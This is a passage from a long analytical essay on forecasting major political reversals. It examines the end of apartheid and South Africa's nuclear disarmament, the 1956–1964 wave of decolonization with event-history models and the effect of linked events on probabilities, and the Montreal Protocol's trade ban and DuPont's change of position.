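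How much sanctions mattered is disputed, and de Klerk's own statements support both sides. In 1990 he called them irrelevant and counterproductive. Twenty years later he said they had probably cost 1.5% of growth a year, which would make an economy about 7% smaller after five years. He added that without his initiative the country would soon have been completely isolated. In 2019 he said sanctions had had little effect on his decision, according to spiked's *FW de Klerk and the destruction of apartheid* (2021).

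Other evidence suggests that sanctions mattered. The Shipping Research Bureau, which monitored the oil embargo, estimated in 1989 that evading it cost the government about $2 billion a year. Hamill, in *FW de Klerk's Great Leap Forward revisited (II)*, also notes that de Klerk's 1990 speech closely matched the conditions the United States Congress had attached to its 1986 sanctions, including the release of political prisoners and talks with representatives of all groups.

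The ANC was in trouble too. Its guerrilla war had never seriously threatened the state, and the Soviet Union under Gorbachev was urging the ANC to negotiate. When communist rule fell in Eastern Europe, the ANC lost many of the governments that had trained, financed and armed it. De Klerk told parliament that, according to his officials, these events weakened the banned organizations. He later said that circumstances for a reasonable settlement would never again be so favourable.

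The fall of the Berlin Wall in November 1989 can't have started the process, which was already four years old. It probably affected the timing and scale of de Klerk's offer. It also weakened his own side, because Pretoria could no longer present itself to the West as an ally against communism. Anyone forecasting South Africa in 1988 would have needed to foresee events in Berlin, so the two reversals are not independent evidence that forecasters underrate such changes.

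### Could anyone have used the stalemate to forecast?

The political scientist I. William Zartman argues that enemies start to negotiate at a "ripe" moment, when two conditions hold. Both sides believe they are in a mutually hurting stalemate, in which neither can escalate to victory and the deadlock is painful to both, though not necessarily equally. Both also believe that a negotiated way out is possible and that the other side is willing to look for one. Zartman (2000), in *Ripeness*, calls South Africa a striking case because fear of a coming catastrophe, more than the casualties already suffered, led the parties to negotiate.

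He says researchers can look for signs of a ripe moment, such as leaders' statements about pain and impasse, material costs, and hints that a deal is possible. These signs allow a rough test, though he does not claim that the theory can predict when a ripe moment will come.

In mid-1986 the signs of pain were clear. Botha had told parliament that April that the country had paid an extra 22 billion rand for oil between 1973 and 1984. There was little sign of a way out, since the government had just declared a national state of emergency. By August 1989 the ANC had published terms for negotiation in the Harare Declaration, which drew on a document Mandela had written in prison, but de Klerk was still campaigning against talks. An observer who applied the theory in September 1989, five months before the speech, would have found half of the second condition missing and lowered the forecast chance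 of a reversal.

Zartman's theory depends on what leaders believe, and the South African government's beliefs were partly hidden and partly not yet formed. In the 1980s one scholar applied the theory to South Africa and thought a ripe moment for negotiation might come once the balance of forces had shifted and a suitable mediator had emerged. The balance did shift, but the parties negotiated without a mediator.

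Zartman also treats ripeness as necessary but not sufficient, and says that a ripe moment can be fleeting or last a long time. To estimate a probability from ripeness, forecasters would have to count every conflict that looked like a hurting stalemate in some past year, just as they would have to count every regime that looked calm.

### What people predicted

Most dated predictions about South Africa came without probabilities, so they can only be sorted by the kind of mistake they made.

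| Date | Forecast | What it got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | R. W. Johnson: the state will crush any black revolt, and its fate depends on foreign money | Little on whether; underrated the effect of revolt |
| 1977 | Critics of apartheid: fundamental change is inevitable, even at the cost of violence | Nothing on whether, but gave no date |
| Aug. 1977 | William Deedes: isolation is hardening the white governments of South Africa and Rhodesia | Whether, for Rhodesia within three years |
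| Feb. 1989 | Archbishop Desmond Tutu: would be very surprised not to see more repression under de Klerk | Whether, within a year |
| Mar. 1989 | Robert Rotberg: de Klerk's record does not suggest he will free Mandela or negotiate power-sharing | Whether, within eleven months |
| 1 Feb. 1990 | Patti Waldmeir: de Klerk's speech will almost certainly disappoint those hoping for the ANC's legalization | When, by one day |

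Johnson's book, *How Long Will South Africa Survive?*, has the best reputation of these. Rian Malan, in The Spectator's *The day of reckoning is nigh* (2015), calls Johnson "spot on" and credits the book with predicting that economic and moral pressure from the West was more likely than the ANC's guerrillas to bring down the regime. The book did identify foreign finance as the weak point, and readers in 2015 remembered this part of the forecast, which had come true. But it also argued that the United States and its allies could not risk letting South Africa fall, and Johnson saw no serious threat to the government from inside the country. The uprising of the 1980s was such a threat, and it helped to drive away foreign money.

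Deedes (1977), in *Unbridgeable gulf*, reviewed Johnson's book and drew the opposite lesson. He had visited Rhodesia, South Africa's white-ruled neighbour, and thought eleven years of sanctions had given it a resilient economy and high morale. White rule there ended in 1980, after a guerrilla war. De Klerk often said he had learned from the mistake of Rhodesia's leaders, who had waited until they were too weak to bargain.

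The critics in the table come from *The White Experience in South Africa* (Gann, 1977), which disagrees with them. They were right that the system would end, but they gave no date, so they could hardly have been wrong. Waldmeir had written an article headlined "Unthinkable starts to look inevitable" five weeks before she misjudged the speech. She seems to have seen where the country was heading and been wrong only about a single day, which is a small mistake for a forecaster.

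Tutu and Rotberg made the more serious error. Like the ANC, they had good reasons to expect no change, but they treated de Klerk's record as a near-certain guide to what he would do in a new job with new information. Tetlock's expert forecasts, unlike theirs, included probabilities, so they allow a better test of how common this error was.

### How peaceful it was

De Klerk had no mandate for the change, as the pro-apartheid Conservative Party kept pointing out. After his party lost a by-election to the Conservatives in February 1992, he called a referendum of white voters and promised to resign if he lost. On 17 March nearly 69% voted to continue negotiating.

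By the usual estimate, about 14,000 people died in political violence between 1990 and the election of April 1994, more than twice as many as in the previous five years, which included the uprising. Much of the killing was between supporters of the ANC and supporters of Inkatha, a Zulu-based movement. Van der Merwe traces Inkatha's conflict with ANC allies in Natal to the early 1980s. Some members of the police secretly armed Inkatha.

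The violence killed roughly 3,300 people a year, well above the 1,000 battle deaths that many researchers use as a threshold for civil war. But that threshold covers only fighting between organized forces, usually with the government on one side, and most of these people did not die in such fighting. The change therefore still counts as peaceful, though narrowly. Killings also influenced the bargaining. The ANC broke off talks in June 1992 after Inkatha supporters massacred 45 people at Boipatong. That September, soldiers shot dead 28 marchers at Bisho, which pushed the two sides back to negotiations. After a white extremist murdered the communist leader Chris Hani in April 1993, negotiators quickly fixed an election date.

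A forecaster who predicted a "peaceful" transition to majority rule could have meant that there would be no civil war, which would have been right, or that fewer than 1,000 people would die, which would have been badly wrong.

De Klerk also misjudged the outcome. He expected his party to keep a large share of power, and in September 1991 it proposed an elaborate system for doing so. The constitution the parties agreed on gave the National Party far less power. Two months before the vote, in his *Speech to fifth session of the Ninth Parliament*, De Klerk was still offering amendments to parties that threatened to stay out, and Inkatha joined only a week before polling began. The ANC won about 63% of the vote and the National Party 20%, and Mandela became president in May.

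### The bombs nobody knew had gone

South Africa also reversed its nuclear weapons policy in these years. By 1989 it had secretly built six nuclear bombs and started a seventh. De Klerk ordered the programme shut down, and technicians took the weapons apart in 1990 and 1991. In July 1991 the country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons. De Klerk did not tell parliament about the bombs until 24 March 1993, and international inspectors then checked his account.

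De Klerk explained that the threat had receded, since Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Cold War was ending, and that South Africa's nuclear bombs had become an obstacle to better foreign relations. Many people suspect the government also did not want to leave the bombs to the ANC.

Other governments had suspected that South Africa had a nuclear weapons programme since 1977, when a Soviet satellite photographed a test site in the Kalahari desert. A forecaster could have given a probability that the country would disarm by the end of 1991. But nobody outside the government could have scored that forecast in December 1991, and a judge using public information would probably have marked the question as unresolved. A question about whether South Africa would join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would have had a clear answer, but the answer would not have shown whether the country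 had given up its bombs or had never built any.

Secret policies distort the historical record because forecasters can include a reversal in a base rate only if someone discloses it. South Africa is the only country known to have built its own nuclear weapons and then dismantled all of them, and if de Klerk had not disclosed this, the number of known cases might still be zero.

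## Change that spreads between states: decolonization

Unlike South Africa's reversal, which was one government's decision, the end of European colonial rule took dozens of decisions, and each made the next more likely. Between 1956 and 1964, 39 colonies and other dependent territories became independent states.

| 1956 | 1957 | 1958 | 1959 | 1960 | 1961 | 1962 | 1963 | 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
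| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 18 | 3 | 7 | 2 | 3 |

France had ruled fourteen of the eighteen new states of 1960. The others were Nigeria and Cyprus (British), the Belgian Congo, and Somalia, which was formed from an Italian-run territory and a British one.

After 1945, according to Jansen and Osterhammel, the political elites of Britain and France expected to hand power to local leaders they trusted, over decades. Some colonial experts accepted that European rule in Asia was ending, but almost all of them thought it would last in Africa.

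### How one colony's independence helped the next

The simplest way decolonization spread was by example. The Gold Coast became independent from Britain as Ghana in March 1957. In December 1958 its leader, Kwame Nkrumah, hosted a conference of African nationalists in Accra, whose guests included Patrice Lumumba, the leader of a new party in the Belgian Congo. Wimmer and Feinstein (2010), in *The Rise of the Nation-State across the World, 1816 to 2001*, argue that a newly independent state shows other nationalists that independence is feasible and that the imperial government no longer has the will to prevent it. The new state also gives them an ally.

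Keeping colonies also became harder. France had about 400,000 soldiers in Algeria by the late 1950s and could not have fought a second war of that size. Wimmer and Feinstein think that the fighting in Algeria and Cameroon left France less able and less willing to obstruct independence in West Africa, and that revolts in Kenya and Malaya made Britain more willing to grant Ghana independence. If they are right, violence in other colonies did much to bring about some of the most orderly transfers of power.

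Rivalry between empires had once discouraged independence, because a government that gave up a colony might see a competitor take it. Japan's conquests in 1941 and 1942 broke European rule across much of Southeast Asia, and by 1945 Japan and Germany had lost their own empires, so this fear faded. Britain, France and Belgium then had a new reason to watch each other. In August 1958 Charles de Gaulle, the French leader, said in Brazzaville, just across the river from the Belgian Congo's capital, Léopoldville, that France's African territories could have independence if they wanted it. According to Infoplease's *Congo, Democratic Republic of the*, the visit greatly impressed Congolese nationalists. Guinea took up de Gaulle's offer that October, and by the end of 1960 the rest of French West and Equatorial Africa had followed.

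The part played by international norms is harder to establish. On 14 December 1960 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 1514, the *Declaration on Granting Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples, 1960*, by 89 votes to none, with nine abstentions that included Britain, France, Belgium and Portugal. It declared that all peoples have a right to self-determination, and that a lack of political, economic, social or educational preparation should never be a pretext for delaying independence. This rejected the reasoning behind every gradual timetable. But the last of the year's eighteen new states, Mauritania, had become independent on 28 November, so the resolution came too late to cause the wave of 1960. Most of the new states were already UN members and voted for the resolution, so the wave helped to bring it about.

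### Thirty years for the Belgian Congo

In December 1955 A. A. J. (Jef) van Bilsen, a Belgian academic and former journalist in the Congo, published a thirty-year plan for the political emancipation of Belgian Africa. *Het manifest Conscience Africaine (1956) en de onafhankelijkheid van Congo* (Mantels, 2005) calls it the first plea for a careful but firm policy aimed at Congolese independence. According to the Belgian aviation history association Vieilles Tiges (2024), the plan implied independence in 1985. The Congo became independent on 30 June 1960, four and a half years after the plan appeared.

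Van Bilsen was proposing a schedule rather than predicting one, so it would be unfair to score him as a forecaster. His plan is more useful as evidence of what Belgians considered daring. Accounts of its reception conflict. According to Infoplease, most Belgians greeted the plan enthusiastically, assuming that their rule would continue for a long time, but people in Belgian politics remembered that those who spoke of emancipation were ridiculed. Either reaction implies that hardly anyone in Belgium thought thirty years was too slow.

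The Belgians had some grounds for confidence. King Baudouin toured the colony in 1955, received a warm welcome and went home reassured. The colonial army had proved reliable in two world wars, and its officers were white. The Congo was far calmer than many other colonies, and they took this calm for consent, much as outsiders did in Eastern Europe.

The plan then sped up decolonization. AfricaMuseum's *The First Elections* recounts how a group of Catholic Congolese around the journal *Conscience africaine* drew on it in 1956 to call for independence in the long term, and how ABAKO, a party based among the Kongo people, replied by demanding independence at once. In January 1959 riots in Léopoldville killed dozens of people. Nine days after they began, the Belgian government promised independence without giving a date. A year later it met Congolese leaders in Brussels and agreed with them on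 30 June 1960.

On the eve of the Belgian Congo's independence, Colin Legum, who covered Africa for the London *Observer*, wrote that the speed of the change made the future impossible to forecast with any certainty, and that nobody was optimistic (Legum, in *The Belgian Congo (II) Towards Independence*). The army mutinied within a week of independence, and the province of Katanga seceded within two weeks. The transfer of power was negotiated, so it counts as a peaceful reversal, but a civil war followed almost immediately.

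### What British officials expected

Britain said it aimed to give its colonies self-government but avoided saying when. In a 1949 House of Lords debate, recorded in UK Parliament's *Colonial Administration*, one speaker quoted the official policy of guiding the colonies to responsible self-government within the Commonwealth and complained of a "most dangerous state of uncertainty" in the territories. The Trinidadian writer George Padmore, an ally of Nkrumah, wrote in *The Gold Coast Revolution* (1953) that no Colonial Secretary of any party had set a time limit. He thought the pace depended on how hard the colonized pushed.

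Officials were a little more specific in private. In May 1947 a Colonial Office committee judged that the Gold Coast, which it considered the most politically advanced African territory, was unlikely to achieve internal self-government in much less than a generation, and that the other territories would take considerably longer. Riots broke out in Accra nine months later. Nkrumah's party won an election in 1951, and the colony largely governed itself from 1954. In January 1959 the Colonial Secretary and the governors of Britain's East African territories set tentative dates for independence that proved badly wrong within three years.

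| Date | Territory | Official or proposed timetable | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1944 | French Africa | No self-government, even in the distant future | Fourteen territories independent in 1960 |
| 1947 | Gold Coast | Internal self-government in not much less than a generation | Largely self-governing in 1954, independent in 1957 |
| 1949 | Italian-run Somalia | Independence after ten years of trusteeship | Independent in July 1960, five months early |
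| 1955 | Belgian Congo | About 1985 (van Bilsen) | Independent in June 1960 |
| 1959 | Tanganyika | About 1970 | Independent in December 1961 |
| 1959 | Uganda and Kenya | About 1975 | Independent in 1962 and 1963 |

Somalia is the exception. The UN General Assembly, not Italy, set a ten-year limit on Italian rule in advance, and Italy kept to it. Elsewhere the ruling power could change the date of independence whenever it liked, and every change made it earlier.

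Statistical evidence suggests that colonies with more schooling or industry did not become independent sooner. This counts against the assumption behind the timetables, that a colony would leave when it was ready.

### Strang's models and a later retest

The sociologist David Strang studied colonial independence with event history analysis, a method borrowed from survival studies. Each colony enters the data when it becomes a dependency and leaves when it becomes independent. The researcher records the colony's circumstances for every year in between and estimates which are associated with a higher yearly rate of independence. Colonies that are still dependent remain in the data, so the analysis isn't limited to those that became independent.

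*Global Patterns of Decolonization, 1500-1987* (Strang 1991) examined the Western overseas empires over nearly five centuries. The yearly rate of decolonization varied greatly between historical periods but hardly at all with how long a territory had been a colony, so a colony held for eighty years was about as likely to leave its empire in a given year as one held for thirty. Strang inferred that the main causes lay outside the colony. A single dominant world power, the rise of anticolonial argument, and the spread of independence within and between empires helped explain changes in the rate.

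An earlier study of his, covering 1870 to 1987, found that independence came faster after the UN resolution of 1960, and more slowly in colonies whose rulers had strong navies. *The Inner Incompatibility of Empire and Nation* argues that states such as Britain and France, which claimed to govern in the name of the people, tended to make the same claim legitimate in their colonies and built colonial legislatures where people could make it. *British and French political institutions and the patterning of decolonization* (1994) adds that such governments were unwilling to give the colonized full citizenship, and also found it distasteful to crush movements modelled on their own ideals.

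Wimmer and Feinstein retested much of this on 145 territories, from 1816 until each became a nation-state or until 2001. They used a logistic model, in which p is the yearly rate and each x is a circumstance such as the number of recent wars:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Raising x₁ by one multiplies the odds by e to the power b₁. In the main model, each new nation-state created in the same empire in the previous five years has a coefficient of 0.124, which multiplies the odds by 1.13. Each one created in the neighbourhood has a coefficient of 0.512, which multiplies them by 1.67. A war elsewhere in the empire multiplies the odds by 1.35, and a war in the territory itself by 1.62. Railway length and literacy rates, which might indicate readiness, did not reliably raise the odds.

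These effects build up. The average territory in their data had roughly a 1% chance of becoming independent each year. If ten colonies have left the same empire in the past five years and two new states have appeared next door, the odds rise nearly tenfold, which brings the chance to about 9% a year. This estimate is rough because it treats the average territory as a neutral starting point.

Wimmer and Feinstein's retest supports only some of Strang's findings. They confirm that independence spread within empires and that strong imperial powers resisted it better, but they find no reliable effect of the number of nation-states in the world or of a single dominant power. They also find no sign that democratic rulers lost their colonies sooner. Strang's worldwide effect disappears if the data stop in 1955, so it depends on African decolonization, which a forecaster in 1955 would have needed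 to predict. For a forecaster, a neighbour's independence is therefore better evidence than a general change in world opinion.

Wimmer and Feinstein's data also have a selection problem, because they include only countries that existed in 2001. Tibet, Kurdistan and Western Sahara are therefore missing, and 139 of the 145 territories eventually became nation-states. This probably makes 1% a year too high as a base rate for all peoples who might have wanted a state. Wimmer and Feinstein think this bias is small because most new states have come out of empires, and no empires are left.

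Even this model would have predicted the 1960 wave poorly. Only three territories (Morocco, Tunisia and Guinea) had left French rule in the previous five years, which would raise the odds for the remaining French colonies by less than half. Annual data cannot capture a wave in which a dozen colonies leave within a few months. Wimmer and Feinstein also expected powerful states to resist, but they single out 1960 and 1991 as waves in which France, Britain and the Soviet Union had the means to keep their territories and did not use them.

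### Why treating linked events as independent goes wrong

Suppose an empire has twenty colonies and a forecaster correctly gives each a 10% chance of independence next year. The expected number of departures is two. If the outcomes are statistically independent, the chance that ten or more colonies leave in the same year is about one in 140,000.

Now suppose there is a one in ten chance that the imperial government loses the will to keep its colonies. If it does, each colony has a 55% chance of leaving that year, and otherwise each has a 5% chance. Each colony's overall chance is still 10% (0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.05), and the expected number of departures is still two. But the chance that ten or more leave is now about 7.5%, roughly ten thousand times higher than if departures were independent of each other. The chance that none leave also rises, from 12% to 32%.

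| | Independent colonies | Linked colonies |
|---|---|---|
| Chance for each colony | 10% | 10% |
| Expected departures | 2 | 2 |
| No departures | 12% | 32% |
| Ten or more departures | 0.0007% | 7.5% |

In the same example, when one named colony leaves, the government is more likely to have lost its will to hold colonies, and the forecast probability that each other colony leaves should rise from 10% to about 33%. After a second departure, it should rise to about 52%. A forecaster who sets each probability in January and leaves it there until December will do badly in a year like 1960, even if every January figure was correct.

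The 39 new states of 1956 to 1964 almost certainly did not arise as statistically independent events at a steady rate. They average 4.3 a year, and at that rate the chance of a given year having eighteen or more, as the peak year did, would be less than one in a million. The chance that at least one of the nine years would have that many is still less than one in 100,000.

Linked events also distort how accurate forecasters appear afterwards. In the made-up empire, about one colony in twenty leaves in nine years out of ten, and forecasts of 10% would seem too high. In the tenth year, eleven in twenty leave, and the same forecasts would seem much too low. Someone who graded the forecasters only on that year would conclude that they had badly underrated change. A fair test has to cover many years or many empires, and there were only a handful of overseas empires.

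### How much of decolonization was peaceful

Of the 39 states that became independent between 1956 and 1964, only Algeria did so through a full-scale war of independence. Insurgents had fought the colonial power in another six (Morocco, Tunisia, Malaya, Cyprus, Cameroon and Kenya), although in each case the final transfer was negotiated. The other 32 had no sustained insurgency against the colonial power. Between 82% and 97% of these cases therefore fit the definition, depending on whether those six count as peaceful.

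The share is lower for 1945 to 1975 as a whole. The Dutch fought Indonesian nationalists from 1945 to 1949, and France fought in Indochina from 1946 to 1954. India gained independence through a negotiated transfer in 1947, but partition created about 15 million refugees and expellees. Jansen and Osterhammel find that no other forced migration of the century displaced so many people in so short a time, and they judge decolonization as a whole to have been violent.

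Portugal held out longest. It fought nationalists in Angola from 1961, in Guinea-Bissau from 1963 and in Mozambique from 1964. In April 1974 army officers, many of them tired of these wars, overthrew the dictatorship in Lisbon, and by November 1975 all five of Portugal's African territories were independent. The change was as sudden as any in this history, and almost nobody died in the coup, but more than a decade of war had brought it about, so the three territories where Portugal fought fall outside the definition. Portugal also fits Strang's political theory, since its rulers did not claim to govern by popular consent and so had less trouble denying self-rule to others, but one case cannot outweigh the wider data.

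### The objection that everybody saw it coming

A reasonable objection is that observers expected the end of empire and missed only its speed. Jansen and Osterhammel think decolonization surprised Britain least, after its long experience of giving self-government to Canada, Australia and others. In October 1958, two years before the great wave of independence, the historian Hans Kohn, quoted in Fabian Klose's *Decolonization and Revolution*, already called the end of Europe's four hundred years of dominion perhaps the greatest revolution of the century.

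For Britain this is mostly right. It is much less true of France, whose officials had ruled out self-government in 1944, or of Belgium and the Netherlands, where many people believed colonial rule was close to permanent. Kohn also wrote after India, Indonesia, Indochina and Ghana had become independent, when the trend was much easier to see than in 1945.

Even where the objection holds, speed matters a great deal to anyone forecasting with a deadline. Someone in December 1955 might have agreed with van Bilsen that the Congo would need thirty years, and had to estimate the chance of independence by the end of 1960. Treating 1985 as a fixed date would give an answer close to zero. Treating thirty years as an average wait, with the same chance every year, would give a yearly rate of about 3.3% and a compounded chance of about 16%. Both answers are consistent with the same broad decline, but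 the second would have been far less wrong.

Expecting the speed of 1960 to continue was a mistake too. Someone who saw eighteen states become independent that year and expected Angola and Mozambique to follow within two years would have been about thirteen years early. White minority rule lasted until 1980 in Rhodesia, and Namibia did not become independent from South Africa until 1990.

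## Industry interests and treaty design: the Montreal Protocol on ozone

The treaty that ended production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) spread from state to state, as decolonization had, but its drafters planned for this by including a penalty for staying out. Private companies made CFCs, so a forecaster had to judge what they would do as well as what governments would do. The largest producer, the American firm DuPont, opposed further limits until 1986. Eighteen months after endorsing them, it announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

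### From a hypothesis to a weak convention

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in Nature that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere, break down and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. Chlorine is a catalyst, so one atom can destroy many ozone molecules. Stratospheric ozone absorbs ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer and damages crops. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foams because they were cheap, had low toxicity and did not burn.

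In 1975 DuPont promised to stop producing CFCs if reputable evidence showed a danger to health. According to *Du Pont*, a Greenpeace paper hostile to the company, a trade magazine quoted DuPont's chairman two weeks later calling the ozone depletion theory "a science fiction tale".

American shoppers and retail brands turned away from CFC aerosols before regulators banned them. Johnson Wax, a household-products company, dropped CFCs from its spray cans in 1975, and others followed. In the late 1970s the US, Canada and Sweden banned nearly all use of CFCs in aerosols. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that DuPont and other American manufacturers lost an estimated 20% of the world market as a result. The ban also left them with spare capacity, and CFC prices did not rise in real terms for more than a decade. The main British and French producers, ICI and Atochem,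 kept selling CFCs for aerosols.

Interest then faded. In 1982 and 1983 the US National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of eventual ozone loss from well over 10% to between 2% and 4%. DuPont stopped funding research on substitutes.

International talks opened in Stockholm in 1982 and soon stalled. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries came to favour extending their domestic aerosol bans worldwide. The European Community favoured a cap on production capacity like the one it already had, which left its factories plenty of room to grow. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed governments to research and cooperation but set no limits. In a separate resolution, the Vienna conference called for another meeting, in 1987 if possible, to adopt a binding protocol.

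### Why DuPont changed sides

In May 1985, two months after the Vienna conference, British scientists reported in Nature that ozone over Antarctica was falling steeply every spring. Scientists had expected slow thinning over decades, and their models had not predicted such a loss. The discovery did not immediately settle the argument about CFCs. Richard Benedick, who became the chief American negotiator in 1986, recalls in *Contrasting Approaches* (1999) that he was told to leave the ozone hole out of his case. Scientists could not yet show that CFCs had caused the hole, and it had shrunk in 1986. Maxwell and Briscoe think the hole changed the politics anyway, because the press and the public responded to the image of a hole as they never had to a declining trend.

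In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, began checking what would happen to ozone if CFC production kept growing. By then, sales for refrigeration, car air conditioning and foams had more than made up for the lost aerosol market. Almost every scenario they ran showed significant ozone loss. Steed and the head of the industry's lobbying alliance also believed that strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted first.

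In a statement sent out with a letter of 26 September 1986, DuPont supported an international protocol to limit CFC emissions. It saw no immediate danger at current emission levels, but said that nobody could specify a safe rate of emissions growth. It said substitutes could be on sale in volume in about five years with the right incentives, which neither the market nor regulators had so far provided.

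The substitutes would sell for five to ten times the price of the most common CFCs, so customers had no reason to buy them while CFCs were legal. If a substitute sold for five times as much and replaced only 40% of the volume, revenue would double, but profit would rise by less, or perhaps not at all, because substitutes also cost more to make. Still, few firms could afford the research to develop them, and refrigerator makers could absorb the higher price because coolant was a small part of a refrigerator's cost. A worldwide limit would also bind the European firms that had gained from the American aerosol ban.

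DuPont's managers said that they had followed the science. One told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect during the week in 1988 when the company decided to abandon CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe reply that the company had already made its commercial choice in 1986. Years later, in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*, another DuPont manager said that in this industry "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle".

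Profit cannot be the whole explanation, because the likely price gap was just as attractive in 1980. That year the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to extend its rules beyond aerosols, and DuPont helped set up the alliance that fought the proposal. By 1986, it had become more likely that rules would come whatever DuPont did. The profit was also uncertain. DuPont's scientists had recommended only holding production at existing levels, and its managers wanted twenty or thirty years to make the change. Electronics companies later found ways to clean circuit boards without CFCs or DuPont's replacements, so DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business.

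A company's opposition is therefore a poor guide to how it will act once it thinks regulation is coming. A forecaster in 1985 who treated industry resistance as a fixed obstacle would have underestimated the chance of regulation. A rise in that chance can also win over a producer, whose support then makes regulation even more likely.

### From half to zero in three years

When negotiations on the protocol began in December 1986, the European Community, Japan and the Soviet Union, which together made about two-thirds of the world's CFCs, opposed strong limits. European producers would accept a ceiling only if it left room for growth. American diplomats sought quiet support from Belgium, Denmark and West Germany inside the Community. They also sent American environmentalists to Britain to encourage awkward questions in Parliament, which drew a formal protest from the British government.

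According to Benedick, Japan and the Soviet Union unexpectedly sided with the United States at the final session in Montreal in September 1987, and the isolated European Community had to compromise. Twenty-four countries signed the Montreal Protocol that month. The treaty froze consumption at 1986 levels, then required a 20% cut by mid-1994 and a further 30% by mid-1999, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*. Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply.

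In March 1988 a panel of scientists found that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7% to 3%. Within about a week DuPont announced it would stop making CFCs. Governments agreed in London in June 1990 to end production entirely.

| Date | What governments agreed for CFCs in developed countries |
|---|---|
| March 1985, Vienna | Research and cooperation, no limits |
| September 1987, Montreal | 50% cut by 1999 |
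| June 1990, London | Complete phase-out by 2000 |
| November 1992, Copenhagen | Complete phase-out by 1996 |

### How a trade ban made joining worthwhile

A country that stays out of an ozone treaty still benefits when other countries cut their emissions, and its factories can sell to customers the members no longer supply. The Montreal negotiators therefore banned trade between members and non-members in CFCs and products containing them.

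The economist Scott Barrett has studied why the Montreal Protocol worked. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) describes a general game that fits the ozone case. Five identical countries each choose whether to protect the ozone layer. A country that protects it gives 2 points to every country, including itself, while a country that does not keeps 5 points for itself. Free trade with another country is worth 3 points.

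Without a trade ban, every country gets 12 points from trade with the other four. If k other countries protect the ozone layer, a country gets 12 + 2(k + 1) points if it also protects it and 12 + 5 + 2k if it does not, so it always gets 3 more points by not protecting it.

With a ban, members trade freely only with members, and outsiders only with outsiders. If k other countries have joined, the payoffs are

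- joining: 2(k + 1) + 3k
- staying out: 5 + 2k + 3(4 − k)

| Other countries that protect the ozone layer (k) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ban, protect | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 | 22 |
| No ban, do not protect | 17 | 19 | 21 | 23 | 25 |
| Ban, join | 2 | 7 | 12 | 17 | 22 |
| Ban, stay out | 17 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 13 |

Without the ban, no country protects the ozone layer and each gets 17 points, although each would get 22 if they all did. With the ban, joining and staying out give equal payoffs at k = 2.5, so a country does better by joining once three others have joined, which makes three the tipping number. Each decision to join makes the next more attractive, as with the protesters' thresholds in Leipzig.

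Even with the ban, a world in which nobody joins is also stable, because a country that joins alone gets 2 points instead of 17. Barrett and Dannenberg's solution is a treaty that takes effect only when three countries have ratified it. A country loses nothing by ratifying if too few others do, and once the treaty is in force the remaining two gain by joining. The Montreal Protocol had a clause of this kind. It needed at least eleven ratifications, from states accounting for two-thirds of world consumption in 1986, and it came into force on 1 January 1989.

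Barrett and Dannenberg also tried the game on groups of five students at two German universities. When any one player could impose the linked game on the group, 19 of 20 groups tried it and 15 of those cooperated successfully. When imposing it took three votes and the players who voted for it had to cooperate, 19 groups again tried it and almost all succeeded. When trade was worth only 1 point, which raises the tipping number to four, fewer than half the groups succeeded under the one-player rule. The players were students earning four cents a point, so the results may not apply to governments, but they suggest that the entry rule matters as well as the penalty.

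Wagner (2016) used the dates countries ratified the protocol to estimate whether one ratification sped up or delayed the next. Barrett and Dannenberg summarize his results as showing that early ratifications brought in others because of the trade ban. Membership grew from 24 signatories to 168 parties by 1999. Barrett (2008) writes in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that no member ever had to use the ban to bring a country in. He thinks the threat was believable because carrying it out would benefit members by keeping production from moving to countries outside the treaty.

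The ban was not the only reason countries joined. An Indian diplomat told Benedick that ozone was a "rich man's problem" and needed a rich man's solution. India and China joined only after the London meeting of 1990 set up a fund to pay poorer countries' costs. India had also expanded its CFC factories, hoping to supply its neighbours, but those countries turned to the newer technology instead.

Tipping points make it easy to underrate the chance that nearly everyone will join. Suppose each of the five countries independently has a 50% chance of joining on its own initiative. Without the ban, the chance that all five join is about 3%. With it, three early members are enough to bring in the rest, and the chance is 50%. A forecaster who judged each country separately and multiplied the results would get an estimate that was too low by a factor of sixteen. Unlike the hidden opposition in Eastern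 Europe, this mechanism was there for anyone to read in the text of the treaty.

### What people expected in 1985 and 1986

In 1985 and 1986, nobody seems to have given a numerical probability for a binding treaty, so no forecast from those years can be scored. The remaining evidence is mostly recollection. Benedick writes that when the talks opened in 1982, "no gambler would have wagered" on a ban eight years later. He also says that a few weeks before the final session in Montreal, many knowledgeable observers still doubted there would be any agreement.

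Benedick was writing twelve years after helping to negotiate the treaty, and his achievement looks greater if the treaty had seemed unlikely. But hindsight bias would have pushed him towards remembering that it had looked likely all along.

The sociologist Reiner Grundmann disputes the usual explanation of the treaty, that a scientific consensus persuaded governments to act. Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, points out that the most important report on long-term ozone loss appeared in 1988, after the treaty, and did not establish the cause. He gives more weight to the aerosol ban, American firms' demand for equal treatment with European ones, and the small number of producers. On his account, much of what made a treaty possible was visible by autumn 1986. But in *The strange success of the Montreal Protocol* (1998), he rejected the idea that one firm's search for profit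 could explain the treaty.

Benedick and Grundmann disagree less than this suggests. Benedick considers science crucial, but he also stresses that there was no evidence during the negotiations that CFCs had depleted ozone. Both accounts imply that a forecaster who waited for proof before raising the odds of a treaty would have raised them too late.

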